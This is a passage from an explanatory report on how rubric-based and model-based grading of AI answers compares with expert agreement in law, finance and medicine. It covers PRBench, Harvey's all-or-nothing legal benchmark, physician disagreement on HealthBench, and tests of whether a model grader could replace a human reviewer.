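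That is a high rate, but it still leaves about one disputed criterion in a typical legal rubric of 17. Some criteria in the New Hampshire rubric could be disputed. An answer that says the officer could expect no privacy in either the house or the driveway can meet four criteria at once, although the rules forbid repetition. The rubric also deducts points for mentioning pretrial defences such as suppression of evidence, which another lawyer might well want to raise after a search without a warrant. The final check covered only the criteria on the list, so it could not measure how often a rubric had left out something important.

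### Why experts agree on criteria but not on answers

Akyürek and colleagues then had two experts apply the rubrics to answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was only 0.589. Among the model graders, GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 with the experts, o4-mini reached 0.603, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. As with HealthBench, the better graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Scale AI uses o4-mini for its scores because it is cheaper than GPT-4.1 and did about as well.

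The gap between 93.9% and 0.589 looks larger than it is because the second figure, a kappa, is corrected for chance agreement. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, the company's page for the legal test, gives the two experts' uncorrected agreement as 79.6%. Together with the kappa, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Without the correction, disagreement rises from 6% about the criteria to 20% about the answers. Some of that rise is probably because the validators only had to accept a finished criterion that colleagues had already reviewed, whereas the graders had to reach their own verdict.

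But applying a criterion is also harder than approving one. The bank's rubric gives 7 points for explaining a "collateral upgrade", which means swapping weaker assets for top-quality ones that lenders accept more readily. Few treasurers would object to this criterion. Suppose an answer says only "exchange corporate bonds for short-term government debt where possible". One expert may mark the criterion as met because the answer describes the swap, while another may mark it as not met because the answer doesn't say how the swap helps. They disagree only about how much the word "explain" requires. Another criterion requires at least five of seven listed assumptions, so a grader has to make up to seven such decisions to reach one verdict.

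More concrete criteria should therefore produce more agreement, as in NOHARM, where physicians reached a kappa of 0.78. Agreement seems to be lower on tests that ask for explanations and arguments. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 649 questions of Chinese law. Its model grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of verdicts, with a kappa that was also 0.589.

Rankings of models are more dependable than verdicts on single answers. Chen and colleagues found that their grader and the experts put 90% of pairs of models in the same order. Three experts worked on every question, and each received between $44 and $74 per question for writing a reference answer and rubric. Applying a finished rubric cost much less, about $1.50 per expert per question.

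### What finance can recalculate

Disagreement over wording matters less when a grader can redo the calculation, which is possible more often in finance than in medicine or law. Suppose the bank holds $110 billion in government bonds and expects net outflows of $100 billion, for a ratio of 110%. If the bonds lose about 5% of their value for each percentage point that yields rise, a rise of 1.5 points lowers their value by about 7.5%. The holdings then fall to about $102 billion and the ratio to about 102%, which a grader can check immediately in a spreadsheet.

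None of the 17 criteria in the bank's rubric requires such a calculation, because the question includes no balance sheet. The formula criterion is the only one classed as financial accuracy and is worth 10 of the 124 available points, while practical usefulness accounts for 75. A grader can easily check whether an answer names three numerical triggers, but has to judge whether they would warn the bank in time. One of the rubric's example triggers is using more than 78% of the credit available within the day. Another treasurer could defend 70% or 85%, and perhaps only a crisis would show which figure was right.

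In many financial questions, a simple calculation rests on an assumption that is hard to check. Akyürek and colleagues include choosing the right discount rate for a project among the decisions in their finance questions. The discount rate is the annual return the company requires, and it determines how much future income is worth today. A project that costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year for 15 years is worth $2.7 million more than its cost at 8%, but $3.3 million less at 9%. Any analyst can confirm both figures, but the decision depends on the choice between 8% and 9%. Likewise, simple arithmetic shows whether a company can borrow more without breaking its lenders' limits, but only after somebody has forecast its earnings. A company deciding whether to hedge against currency movements now or wait can observe the outcome later, but a lucky movement in the exchange rate would not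 show that waiting was wise.

Akyürek and colleagues' results suggest that calculation errors were not what limited the models' scores. When they gave three models a code interpreter, which performs calculations exactly, in addition to web search, none scored higher on the hard finance questions than with search alone. The question writers had designed the questions to need no tools, so this result reflects what PRBench measures more than what finance requires. The models did have trouble showing their formulas, steps and data, which the finance rubrics reward under the heading "process transparency and auditability". These omissions make an answer harder to verify even when its conclusion is right, because another professional has to reconstruct the work before checking it.

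### Scores since 2025

In 2025, the best scores on PRBench's full sets were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now leads on the full sets in both fields, with 59.5 out of 100 in finance, according to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, and 61.6 in law. PRBench's hard subsets contain the half of the tasks on which models did worst. The best 2025 scores on them were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law, both by GPT-5 Pro.

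Other developers' newer models have gained little or nothing. In law, GPT-6 Astra scores 48.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 47.6, compared with 49.9 for GPT-5 Pro, differences within the margin of error. Yet a year of development very probably added some legal ability. Part of the score may depend on matching the points one expert chose, such as naming a particular case, even when a good answer could leave them out. Length may also affect scores, since the leaderboard doesn't adjust for it, but in 2025 some of the longest answers scored lower than the best ones despite being nearly twice as long.

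### All-or-nothing grading

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, gives no partial credit in its Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, because a reader can't tell from a score of 60 whether the answer lacked refinements or the one fact that would have changed the client's decision. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task imitates a partner's request to a junior lawyer, with a short instruction and a folder of documents.

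In one task, a client is buying a fictional software company for $458 million. The AI has to find every contract clause that a change of owner would trigger, such as one that turns an exclusive licence into a non-exclusive one, and write a memo for the client's board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that its writers planted in the documents, and the memo passes only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Planting the issues makes omissions easy to detect, because it provides a complete list to compare the memo with, which nobody has in a real acquisition.

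Readers without a checklist can easily overlook an omission. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese legal test, gives the example of an answer about a divorced couple's lottery winnings. The answer received 76.5 points out of 80 when graded without a rubric but 49 with one, partly because it challenged a receipt on the ground of fraud without considering misunderstanding, and did not cite the law on dividing shared property.

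All-or-nothing grading turns small error rates into large failure rates. If an answer has an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, it has about a 42% chance of meeting all 17 criteria in a median PRBench legal rubric (0.95^17). With 60 criteria, the chance falls to about 5%.

Early results were in that range. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* that Claude Opus 4.7 came first, passing 7.1% of tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run on 120 unpublished tasks, Gemini 4 Argon led on November 19. It passed 27.1% of the tasks and met 96.3% of the criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% and met 94.6%, so the two models were almost eleven points apart on tasks but less than two apart on criteria. If Argon's errors were independent and these tasks also averaged 60 criteria, it would have passed only about 10% of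 them. Its errors probably cluster, since missing one planted issue can mean failing all the criteria attached to it.

The rule also magnifies mistakes in the test and in the grading. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria from the 120 tasks because no answer could meet them, and any one of them would have made its task impossible to pass. If a grader wrongly fails just 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a 60-criterion task passes only 55% of the time. With partial credit, the same grading errors would lower its score by about one point.

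A memo can meet every criterion and still be unsound, because no rubric can list every false statement a model might invent. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also compares each document with its sources. A hallucination (a made-up claim) reduces the task's score to zero if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The scores are not comparable with those from Vals AI.

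| Model | Criteria met | Serious hallucinations per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3, which leads PRBench, meets the most criteria of these four models and passes the fewest tasks.

All-or-nothing grading suits work that a client will rely on without redoing it, such as the acquisition memo. When a senior lawyer will revise a draft, its value depends on whether its faults are visible, so partial credit is not necessarily fairer. She can correct a badly worded recommendation as she reads, but to discover that the memo overlooked a contract, she has to go back through the documents, which is much of the work she had hoped to avoid.

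Harvey's rule is too strict where a rubric mixes vital points with minor ones. Harvey's criteria cover formatting choices as well as deadlines and dollar amounts, and failing any of them fails the task. A compromise based on PRBench's levels would be to require every critically important criterion and give partial credit for the rest. That would work only if the writers kept the top level for essential points. The New Hampshire rubric puts more than half of its criteria at that level, including the citation of one particular court decision.

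## How often physicians disagree about the same AI answer

HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' verdicts about as often as physicians matched one another's, which is reassuring only if physicians agree consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas measured how often physicians agree, using the 60,896 verdicts that OpenAI had collected to test the grader. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

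They agreed on the other 77.5%, but chance alone could produce most of that. As an illustration, suppose every case had exactly two graders. Physicians marked 77% of items as met, so two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646). Correcting for chance gives:

kappa = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

Physicians were therefore about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is low compared with the 0.589 that experts reached on PRBench, but not unusual for medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 in which clinicians diagnosing major depression reached only 0.28.

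Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria they reviewed, yet their kappa was close to zero. They had approved almost everything, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. HealthBench's verdicts are more evenly split, but its kappa is still best compared with kappas from tests with a similar share of "met" verdicts.

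### Where the variation comes from

A verdict can depend on how strict the physician is, how demanding the criterion is and how good the reply is. Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in verdicts came from the physician and how much from the criterion.

The identity of the grading physician accounted for 2.4%. Some physicians are slightly stricter than others, but removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so OpenAI could not have fixed the disagreement by dismissing a few harsh graders.

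The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, because replies meet some criteria far more often than others. This mostly reflects how difficult the criteria are, and physicians can agree that a reply fails a difficult one. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreements between physicians, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method.

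The remaining 81.8% is the residual, everything the model leaves out. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus each physician's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case. If one reply explains a drug's bleeding risk and another does not, and both physicians notice, the difference between the replies also ends up in the residual.

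The split rate allows a rough correction, again assuming two graders per case. A yes-or-no verdict that comes out "met" 77% of the time has a variance of 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. The variance between physicians judging the same case is half the split rate, or 0.1125, which is about 64% of the total. Physicians share the other 36%, the same figure as the kappa. Subtracting the published shares for physicians and criteria gives this estimate:

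| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Strict and lenient physicians | 2.4% |
| Easy and difficult criteria | 15.8% |
| Differences between replies that physicians agree on | about 21% |
| Disagreement about the particular case | about 61% |

The last two rows divide the residual. Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest source by far, but about a quarter of what looked like disagreement is probably physicians agreeing about which replies are good and which are bad.

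### What predicts a split

Most of the features Borgohain and Mariathas tested did not predict which cases physicians disagreed on. Among 26 medical specialties, no two had significantly different rates of disagreement. Physicians also did not agree more often when grading cases in their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

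Physicians split more often on criteria that required a value judgement, such as whether advice was appropriate, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. A classifier using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the conversation, reply and criterion did no better than chance at identifying the split cases. Simple features such as word counts did a little better, but not well enough to be useful. Developers therefore can't yet rely on software like this to find the contested cases and send only those to a larger panel.

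The quality of the reply predicted disagreement better. Physicians mostly agreed about very good and very bad replies and split on those in between. These middling replies can be plausible but leave something important implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who should avoid a drug. In *ClinConsensus*, where two groups of physicians graded the same 5,750 answers, the largest disagreements often involved such answers.

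This link between quality and disagreement comes partly from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. They used the share of physicians' verdicts that were "met", so a reply that scored near 50% almost necessarily divided its graders. When they left the case in question out of the measure, quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Missing information had a clearer effect. For part of the dataset, a separate group of physicians had already labelled what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained:

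| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference to how often physicians disagreed. A plausible explanation is that when a question is open, physicians can agree that the reply should say so. But if a patient leaves out her other medications, one physician may want the reply to ask about them while another is satisfied with a general warning.

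Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because it explains only 3.4% of the variation, but it is larger in practical terms. If physicians had split on the cases with missing or unclear information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the disagreement rate across all three groups would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, removing nearly a third of the splits. Filling the gaps might not achieve this, because conversations with missing context may also come with different criteria, such as whether the reply asks a follow-up question. A direct test would add the missing facts to the same conversations and collect new replies and verdicts. Physicians would agree more often on a test without gaps, but it would resemble practice less because real patients leave things out.

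### How high a grader could score

Disagreement between physicians limits how well any model grader can match them. As an illustration, suppose each case has a true label and each physician independently gets it wrong with the same probability, e. Two physicians split when exactly one of them is wrong:

2e(1 − e) = 0.225, so e ≈ 0.13

Each physician would be wrong about 13% of the time, so a perfect grader would match a single physician only about 87% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the perfect grader would have a macro F1 of about 0.78, and a second physician about 0.68. GPT-4.1's actual score of 0.709 is between the two, and it looks much better against these figures than against a perfect score of 1.

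Neither assumption holds up well. A true label plausibly exists for whether a reply mentions bleeding, but it is less clear that one exists for whether an explanation is adequate. Three language models classified most of the content of HealthBench's consensus criteria as value-laden, like the second example. On such criteria, an "error" may only be a minority opinion.

Physicians also make more errors on some cases than on others. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three radiologists with the majority verdict of five others on 500 chest X-rays. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were close to unanimous, but only 63% when the five had split three to two. If radiologists erred independently on 5% of findings, regardless of difficulty, the three would have matched even a three-to-two majority about 90%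 of the time. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports the same pattern for skin conditions, with dermatologists' accuracy falling from 92% on cases where a panel of three had been unanimous to 62% where all three had disagreed.

The best possible grader would match a single physician less often if some cases were harder than others. At the extreme, physicians might all agree on 55% of HealthBench cases and be evenly divided on the other 45%. Two physicians would still disagree on 22.5% of all cases, but any verdict on a divided case would match only half the physicians, so even the best grader would match a single physician 77.5% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases with the same disagreement rate give a maximum between 77.5% and 87%.

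The split rate doesn't count errors that physicians share, such as relying on the same outdated guideline, so the 13% could underestimate how often physicians are wrong. A grader that correctly applies the new guideline will also lose marks for disagreeing with them.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects this ceiling and not a weakness of the model. More recent evidence suggests that graders also make many mistakes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five model graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a sample of the HealthBench verdicts and left out the cases where physicians had tied. Without the ties, a perfect grader should have had a macro F1 close to 1, but the majority verdict of the five graders scored only 0.62 to 0.69, depending on how the criteria were presented. Three of the five were small models, and all of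 them ran with little or no reasoning, so a better setup might score higher. But disagreement between physicians can't be the main reason for a low score on cases where they mostly agreed.

Some of the mistakes were unrelated to medicine. One criterion is met only if the reply does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a reply consisting of questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met.

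Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the five criteria that divided the graders most. On HealthBench, this did not detectably improve the graders' agreement with one another or with physicians. When the researchers did the same with criteria for news summaries, the graders agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not increase. A model's rewrite can make an ambiguous criterion precise without giving it the meaning the experts intended.

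A good grader can match physicians better than they match one another, because a second physician makes mistakes too. In the illustration above, the perfect grader matches a physician 87% of the time, and another physician does so only 77.5%. Even so, researchers sometimes treat agreement between physicians as the most a grader can achieve. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical test, reports an F1 of 0.89 between physicians and calls it the "theoretical upper bound" for its grader, which reached 0.76.

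*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) may offer a real example of AI models agreeing with a physician majority more closely than a single physician does. A jury of ten models judged whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The margins of error overlap, and spotting a fact is easier than judging an explanation, but the result shows why agreement between physicians is better treated as a benchmark for AI models than as a limit on how well they can do.

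### Disagreement elsewhere in medicine

Physicians disagreed about important judgements long before they began grading AI answers. Breast biopsies are a useful comparison because the pathologist's reading is usually the standard for judging other tests. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 biopsies, one slide per biopsy, and three experts set the reference diagnoses. The pathologists matched the experts on 75.3% of readings. Forty-nine of the pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later.

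| Reference diagnosis | Matched the experts | Two pathologists agreed | Same pathologist agreed with earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |

As with HealthBench replies, agreement was high for the clearest cases and poor for borderline ones. The overall rate depends on how many difficult cases a study includes. Atypia made up 30% of the slides in this study, but only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, a later analysis estimated that the experts would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. HealthBench's 22.5% likewise reflects its own mix of conversations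 and criteria, and the rate could be much higher or lower for one clinic's questions.

The repeat readings suggest that much of the disagreement between experts comes from inconsistency within each expert. For atypia, two different pathologists disagreed 57% of the time, and one pathologist reading the same slide twice gave different readings 47% of the time. If the physicians grading HealthBench were similarly inconsistent, most of their splits would also occur if one physician graded each case twice. This is a guess, because no physician graded the same HealthBench case twice. The cause of disagreement affects how to reduce it. Averaging more verdicts reduces the effect of random inconsistency, while physicians with lasting differences of opinion have to discuss them or agree on a common standard.

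An answer that matches the experts' can also be wrong about the patient. The biopsy researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted the women's outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses did.

MedHELM, a collection of medical tests from Stanford, is a closer comparison to HealthBench. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians rated 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions, all written by models, for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Agreement between clinicians, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.43. Agreement between a jury of three models and the clinicians was 0.47, and the paper concludes that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other.

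The evidence for that conclusion is thin. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury and 0.30 to 0.59 for the clinicians. The jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with one another on the patients' questions (0.63 against 0.52), but less on the notes (0.31 against 0.46). These results are compatible with the jury being better than a clinician, equally good or considerably worse.

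The 0.43 also overstates how consistent individual clinicians are. Bedi and colleagues first adjusted the scores to remove differences in strictness, then calculated the reliability of two clinicians' average score. The standard formula for converting this to one clinician's reliability gives 0.43 / (2 − 0.43), or about 0.27. Borgohain and Mariathas contrast the 0.43 with their own figure of 2.4%, but the 0.43 is the share of variation that comes from the outputs, while the 2.4% is the share that comes from the physicians' strictness. HealthBench's closest equivalent to the 0.27 is its kappa of about 0.36, so physicians were, if anything, slightly more consistent when applying HealthBench's specific criteria than when giving general ratings.

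### What to do with split labels

To score a grader, researchers have to decide what to do when physicians disagree. The simplest method is to take a majority vote. If physicians erred independently 13% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong only about 5% of the time. But when physicians are evenly divided, the result depends on who is on the panel, even with more votes. A majority vote can rarely settle disagreements in HealthBench, because exactly two physicians graded 94% of its cases. Leaving out the ties, as Han and Kim did, gives cleaner labels but removes many of the cases that require the most judgement.

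A majority vote also limits the influence of one expert who often disagrees with the others. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists labelled features of 204 images of skin cancer. Three of them gave nearly the same labels on 74% to 78% of images, while the fourth matched each of the others on only about half. A simple majority and a more elaborate method of combining labels produced nearly the same result on 98% of images. Collecting labels from several experts may therefore matter much more than how researchers combine them.

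The alternative is adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case or another expert decides. It works best when an expert has overlooked something. On one of the biopsy slides, two of the three experts at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer. The third expert's reading led to a discussion that corrected the mistake, whereas a majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis. The panel needed four full-day meetings to settle its 240 cases, which would be impractical for 29,511.

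Adjudication is less convincing when the experts have all seen the same facts but weigh them differently. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's verdict is then just one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have chosen the other side. Recording only the final label hides from later readers whether the experts were unanimous or closely divided.

Researchers can preserve information about disagreement by keeping every physician's verdict. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that a two-to-one vote differs from a unanimous one, and recommends measures that score a model against the spread of opinion. If 60% of physicians think a reply meets a criterion, a grader that estimates a 60% chance of "met" would score better than one that estimates 0% or 100%. This method requires enough physicians to estimate the spread. HealthBench usually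 has two, so the measured share of physicians who chose "met" can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed, which can reveal differences that an average hides. On X-rays where radiologists were nearly unanimous about whether a medical device was visible, other radiologists had an F1 of 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored more than 22 points lower. Where the reference radiologists split three to two, the other radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, and the models averaged slightly higher, at 0.76. In Rikhye's dermatology results, the AI was about ten points behind dermatologists on unanimous cases and level with them on the most disputed ones. A test with many disputed cases can therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert.

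For a test like HealthBench, we think it is best to keep all the verdicts, judge graders mainly on cases where several physicians agree, and report the disputed cases separately. Adjudication is worth its cost where a wrong label could hide a serious danger to the patient, or where the physicians' notes suggest that one of them missed something. Most of the cost of this approach is in recruiting a third or fourth physician for each case, because publishing the individual verdicts costs almost nothing. OpenAI published HealthBench's verdicts, which allowed other researchers to measure the disagreement.

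## How lawyers grade the same legal work

German law schools mark written exams from 0 to 18 points, and 4 is a pass. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (roughly "a different grade from every grader", 2024), Hufeld tested how much the mark depends on the grader. Fifteen students answered a practice exam about a restaurant that had lost its licence, and 23 graders each marked ten of the answers with the help of a suggested solution. Each answer was marked by 15 or 16 graders.

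On average, the highest mark for an answer was 6.47 points above the lowest. Marks for one answer ranged from 4 to 14, and for another from 3 (a fail) to 11. Four answers had a failing average, yet 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

One unusual mark among 15 is enough to widen the gap, so 6.47 points overstates the difference a student would see between two examiners. Bavaria calls in a third examiner for its state exam when the first two differ by at least three points. In Hufeld's table of marks, two graders of the same answer differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

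Some graders were stricter than others. Their average marks ranged from 4.7 to 10.0, although Hufeld had chosen the sets of answers to be about equally good. Hufeld's figures imply that general strictness explains roughly a third of the disagreement, and that the rest comes from graders reacting differently to particular answers. For example, the grader who gave one answer its lowest mark, a 4, gave another an 11, which nobody exceeded. General strictness explains far less of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians. It probably affects marks more on an 18-point scale than on a criterion that is either met or not.

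Hufeld also reports intraclass correlations (ICCs), which rise when graders agree more closely but also when the answers differ more in quality. The ICC was 0.86 for five answers whose average marks ran from 3.0 to 14.1, but 0.50 for five whose averages ran from 3.5 to 8.7. Graders were only slightly more consistent on the first five, where marks typically differed from the average by 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 on the others. The ICC was higher mainly because the first five answers varied more in quality. A wider range of quality can raise any correlation between graders, including one between a model and lawyers.

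### BenGER: a model grader among human reviewers

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) take such disagreement as given and ask whether a model's marks fall within its range. BenGER, short for Benchmark for German Law, includes 596 exam-style cases. A German case solution follows a fixed order: state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude. In the restaurant case, a student would cite the rule that a licence holder must be reliable, explain what "reliable" means, compare that with what the owner did, and decide whether the authorities could withdraw the licence.

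A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, grades each solution out of 100 points on ten aspects. A correct result is worth 20 points, while legal knowledge and applying the law to the facts are worth 15 each. A solution needs 50 points to pass, which corresponds to 4 on the German scale.

To check the model grader, Nagl and colleagues took 15 cases and chose three solutions to each: one by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution using the same rubric as the model grader, without knowing who had written it.

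| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference from the reviewers' average (out of 100) | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The reviewers were inconsistent too, so a perfect correlation wasn't possible. Their ICC implies that another reviewer's marks would correlate at about 0.73 with the average of three colleagues' marks over all 45 solutions, and at about 0.77 on those written by models. GPT-5.4-mini therefore did about as well as another reviewer on people's work and probably worse on models' work. The second result matters more for a benchmark, because models write most of the answers to be graded.

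Nagl and colleagues report that the three marks for a solution typically spanned 5.2 points on the German scale, which they consider in line with Hufeld's results. But the gap between the highest and lowest marks should be smaller with three graders than with Hufeld's fifteen. If the marks varied as much as in Hufeld's study, the gap would average only about 3.1 points. BenGER's reviewers therefore seem to have disagreed more than Hufeld's graders, despite having a detailed rubric. This may be because their cases were harder than a beginners' exam. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025), a German study of exam marking, concluded that graders are more objective when they use a points scheme.

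### Testing whether a model could replace a reviewer

A researcher can't tell from a correlation of 0.76 whether to trust the model with a reviewer's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test, which a model passes if it agrees with a group of reviewers at least as well as a typical member does.

The test starts by setting one reviewer aside. For each solution she marked, it measures how far her mark and the model's mark are from those of the remaining reviewers. If the remaining two gave marks a and b, the distance of a mark x is:

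distance = √(((x − a)² + (x − b)²) / 2)

Suppose three reviewers give a solution 49, 58 and 64 points, and the model gives it 55. The test compares the model with the reviewer who gave 49 by measuring how far each is from the other two marks. The model's distance is 6.7 and the reviewer's is 12.4, so the model wins on this solution. If the distances are equal, both win.

The next step is to calculate the share of solutions on which the model wins and the share on which the reviewer wins. Because a model is much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow it to do slightly worse. Nagl and colleagues set this allowance at 0.15, the value suggested for skilled reviewers who are not full experts. The model then beats the reviewer if:

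model's share > reviewer's share − 0.15

A model that wins on 45% of solutions while the reviewer wins on 55% can still succeed, because the threshold is 40%. But it has to exceed that threshold by enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, so the researchers apply a significance test, corrected for testing several reviewers at once.

They then repeat the procedure, setting aside each of the other reviewers in turn. The model's winning rate is the proportion of reviewers it beats, and a rate of at least 0.5 means the model can replace a reviewer.

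On the solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, for a winning rate of 0.60. The other four models reached at most 0.40. On the solutions written by models, Claude Opus 4.7 beat one reviewer and the other five models beat none, so all six failed.

These results are tentative because each BenGER reviewer had marked few solutions: 14 to 21 by people and 7 to 11 by models. Calderon and colleagues recommend between 50 and 100 examples. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

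The shortage of data also makes a failure hard to interpret. Averaged over the five reviewers, Opus 4.7 was at least as close to the others as the set-aside reviewer was for 54% of solutions by people and 64% of solutions by models. Despite this improvement, its winning rate fell from 0.60 to 0.20, because a model can hardly show a significant advantage on seven or eleven solutions. GPT-5.4-mini's average, by contrast, fell from 62% to 41%, so its failure probably reflects a real weakness.

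The test's inventors and new colleagues have since revised it in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). They explain that the original suits cases where the same people mark every item. In BenGER, only three of the five reviewers marked each solution. The new test repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, swaps one for the model's mark and checks whether the three marks still agree about as well as before. By default, it lets disagreement grow by at most 10%. About 100 items are often enough, more than twice as many as BenGER's reviewers marked. Across 20 datasets, including text, images and audio, models passed in 35% of the combinations they tried, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

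Passing either test shows only that a model is about as good as one reviewer, which is a low standard if the reviewers differ widely.

The choice of grader also affects absolute marks much more than rankings. When Nagl and colleagues had six models grade the same AI-written solutions, Opus 4.7 passed 58% of them and Qwen3.5-397B passed 88%. Yet GPT-5.4-mini's ranking of the 12 AI systems had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the other five graders' rankings. BenGER can therefore show fairly reliably which system is better at German law, but not how many of a system's answers a German examiner would pass.

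### Comparing answers instead of marking them

If graders rank answers more consistently than they mark them, researchers could ask only for the ranking. In Hufeld's table, for example, one answer received between 2 and 6 points and another between 5 and 10, so a strict grader could give the better answer fewer points than a lenient grader gave the worse one. But 15 of the 16 graders who marked both gave the same answer the higher mark.

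Comparative judgement makes use of this consistency. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can put a value on one of them. Education researchers have since graded essays by asking graders which of two is better. This removes differences in strictness, because a strict grader and a lenient one can make the same choice, but it doesn't remove disagreement about what makes an answer good. Two other answers in Hufeld's study averaged 8.4 and 8.9 points, and eight graders preferred one while eight preferred the other.

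GDPval, the test of AI work in 44 occupations, also relies on comparative judgement. But it did not have the same experts score the same work with rubrics, so it can't show whether comparison was the better choice.

### JudgmentBench: both methods on the same tasks

In May 2026, researchers from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey published *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a direct test of the two methods on legal work. It used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey test written by former lawyers at large firms. One task is to redraft a clause in the client's favour, and another is to write questions for a first interview with a defendant. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

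To compare the two methods, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they knew without using either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts differed only in the level requested for six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers couldn't use court decisions to rank answers, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

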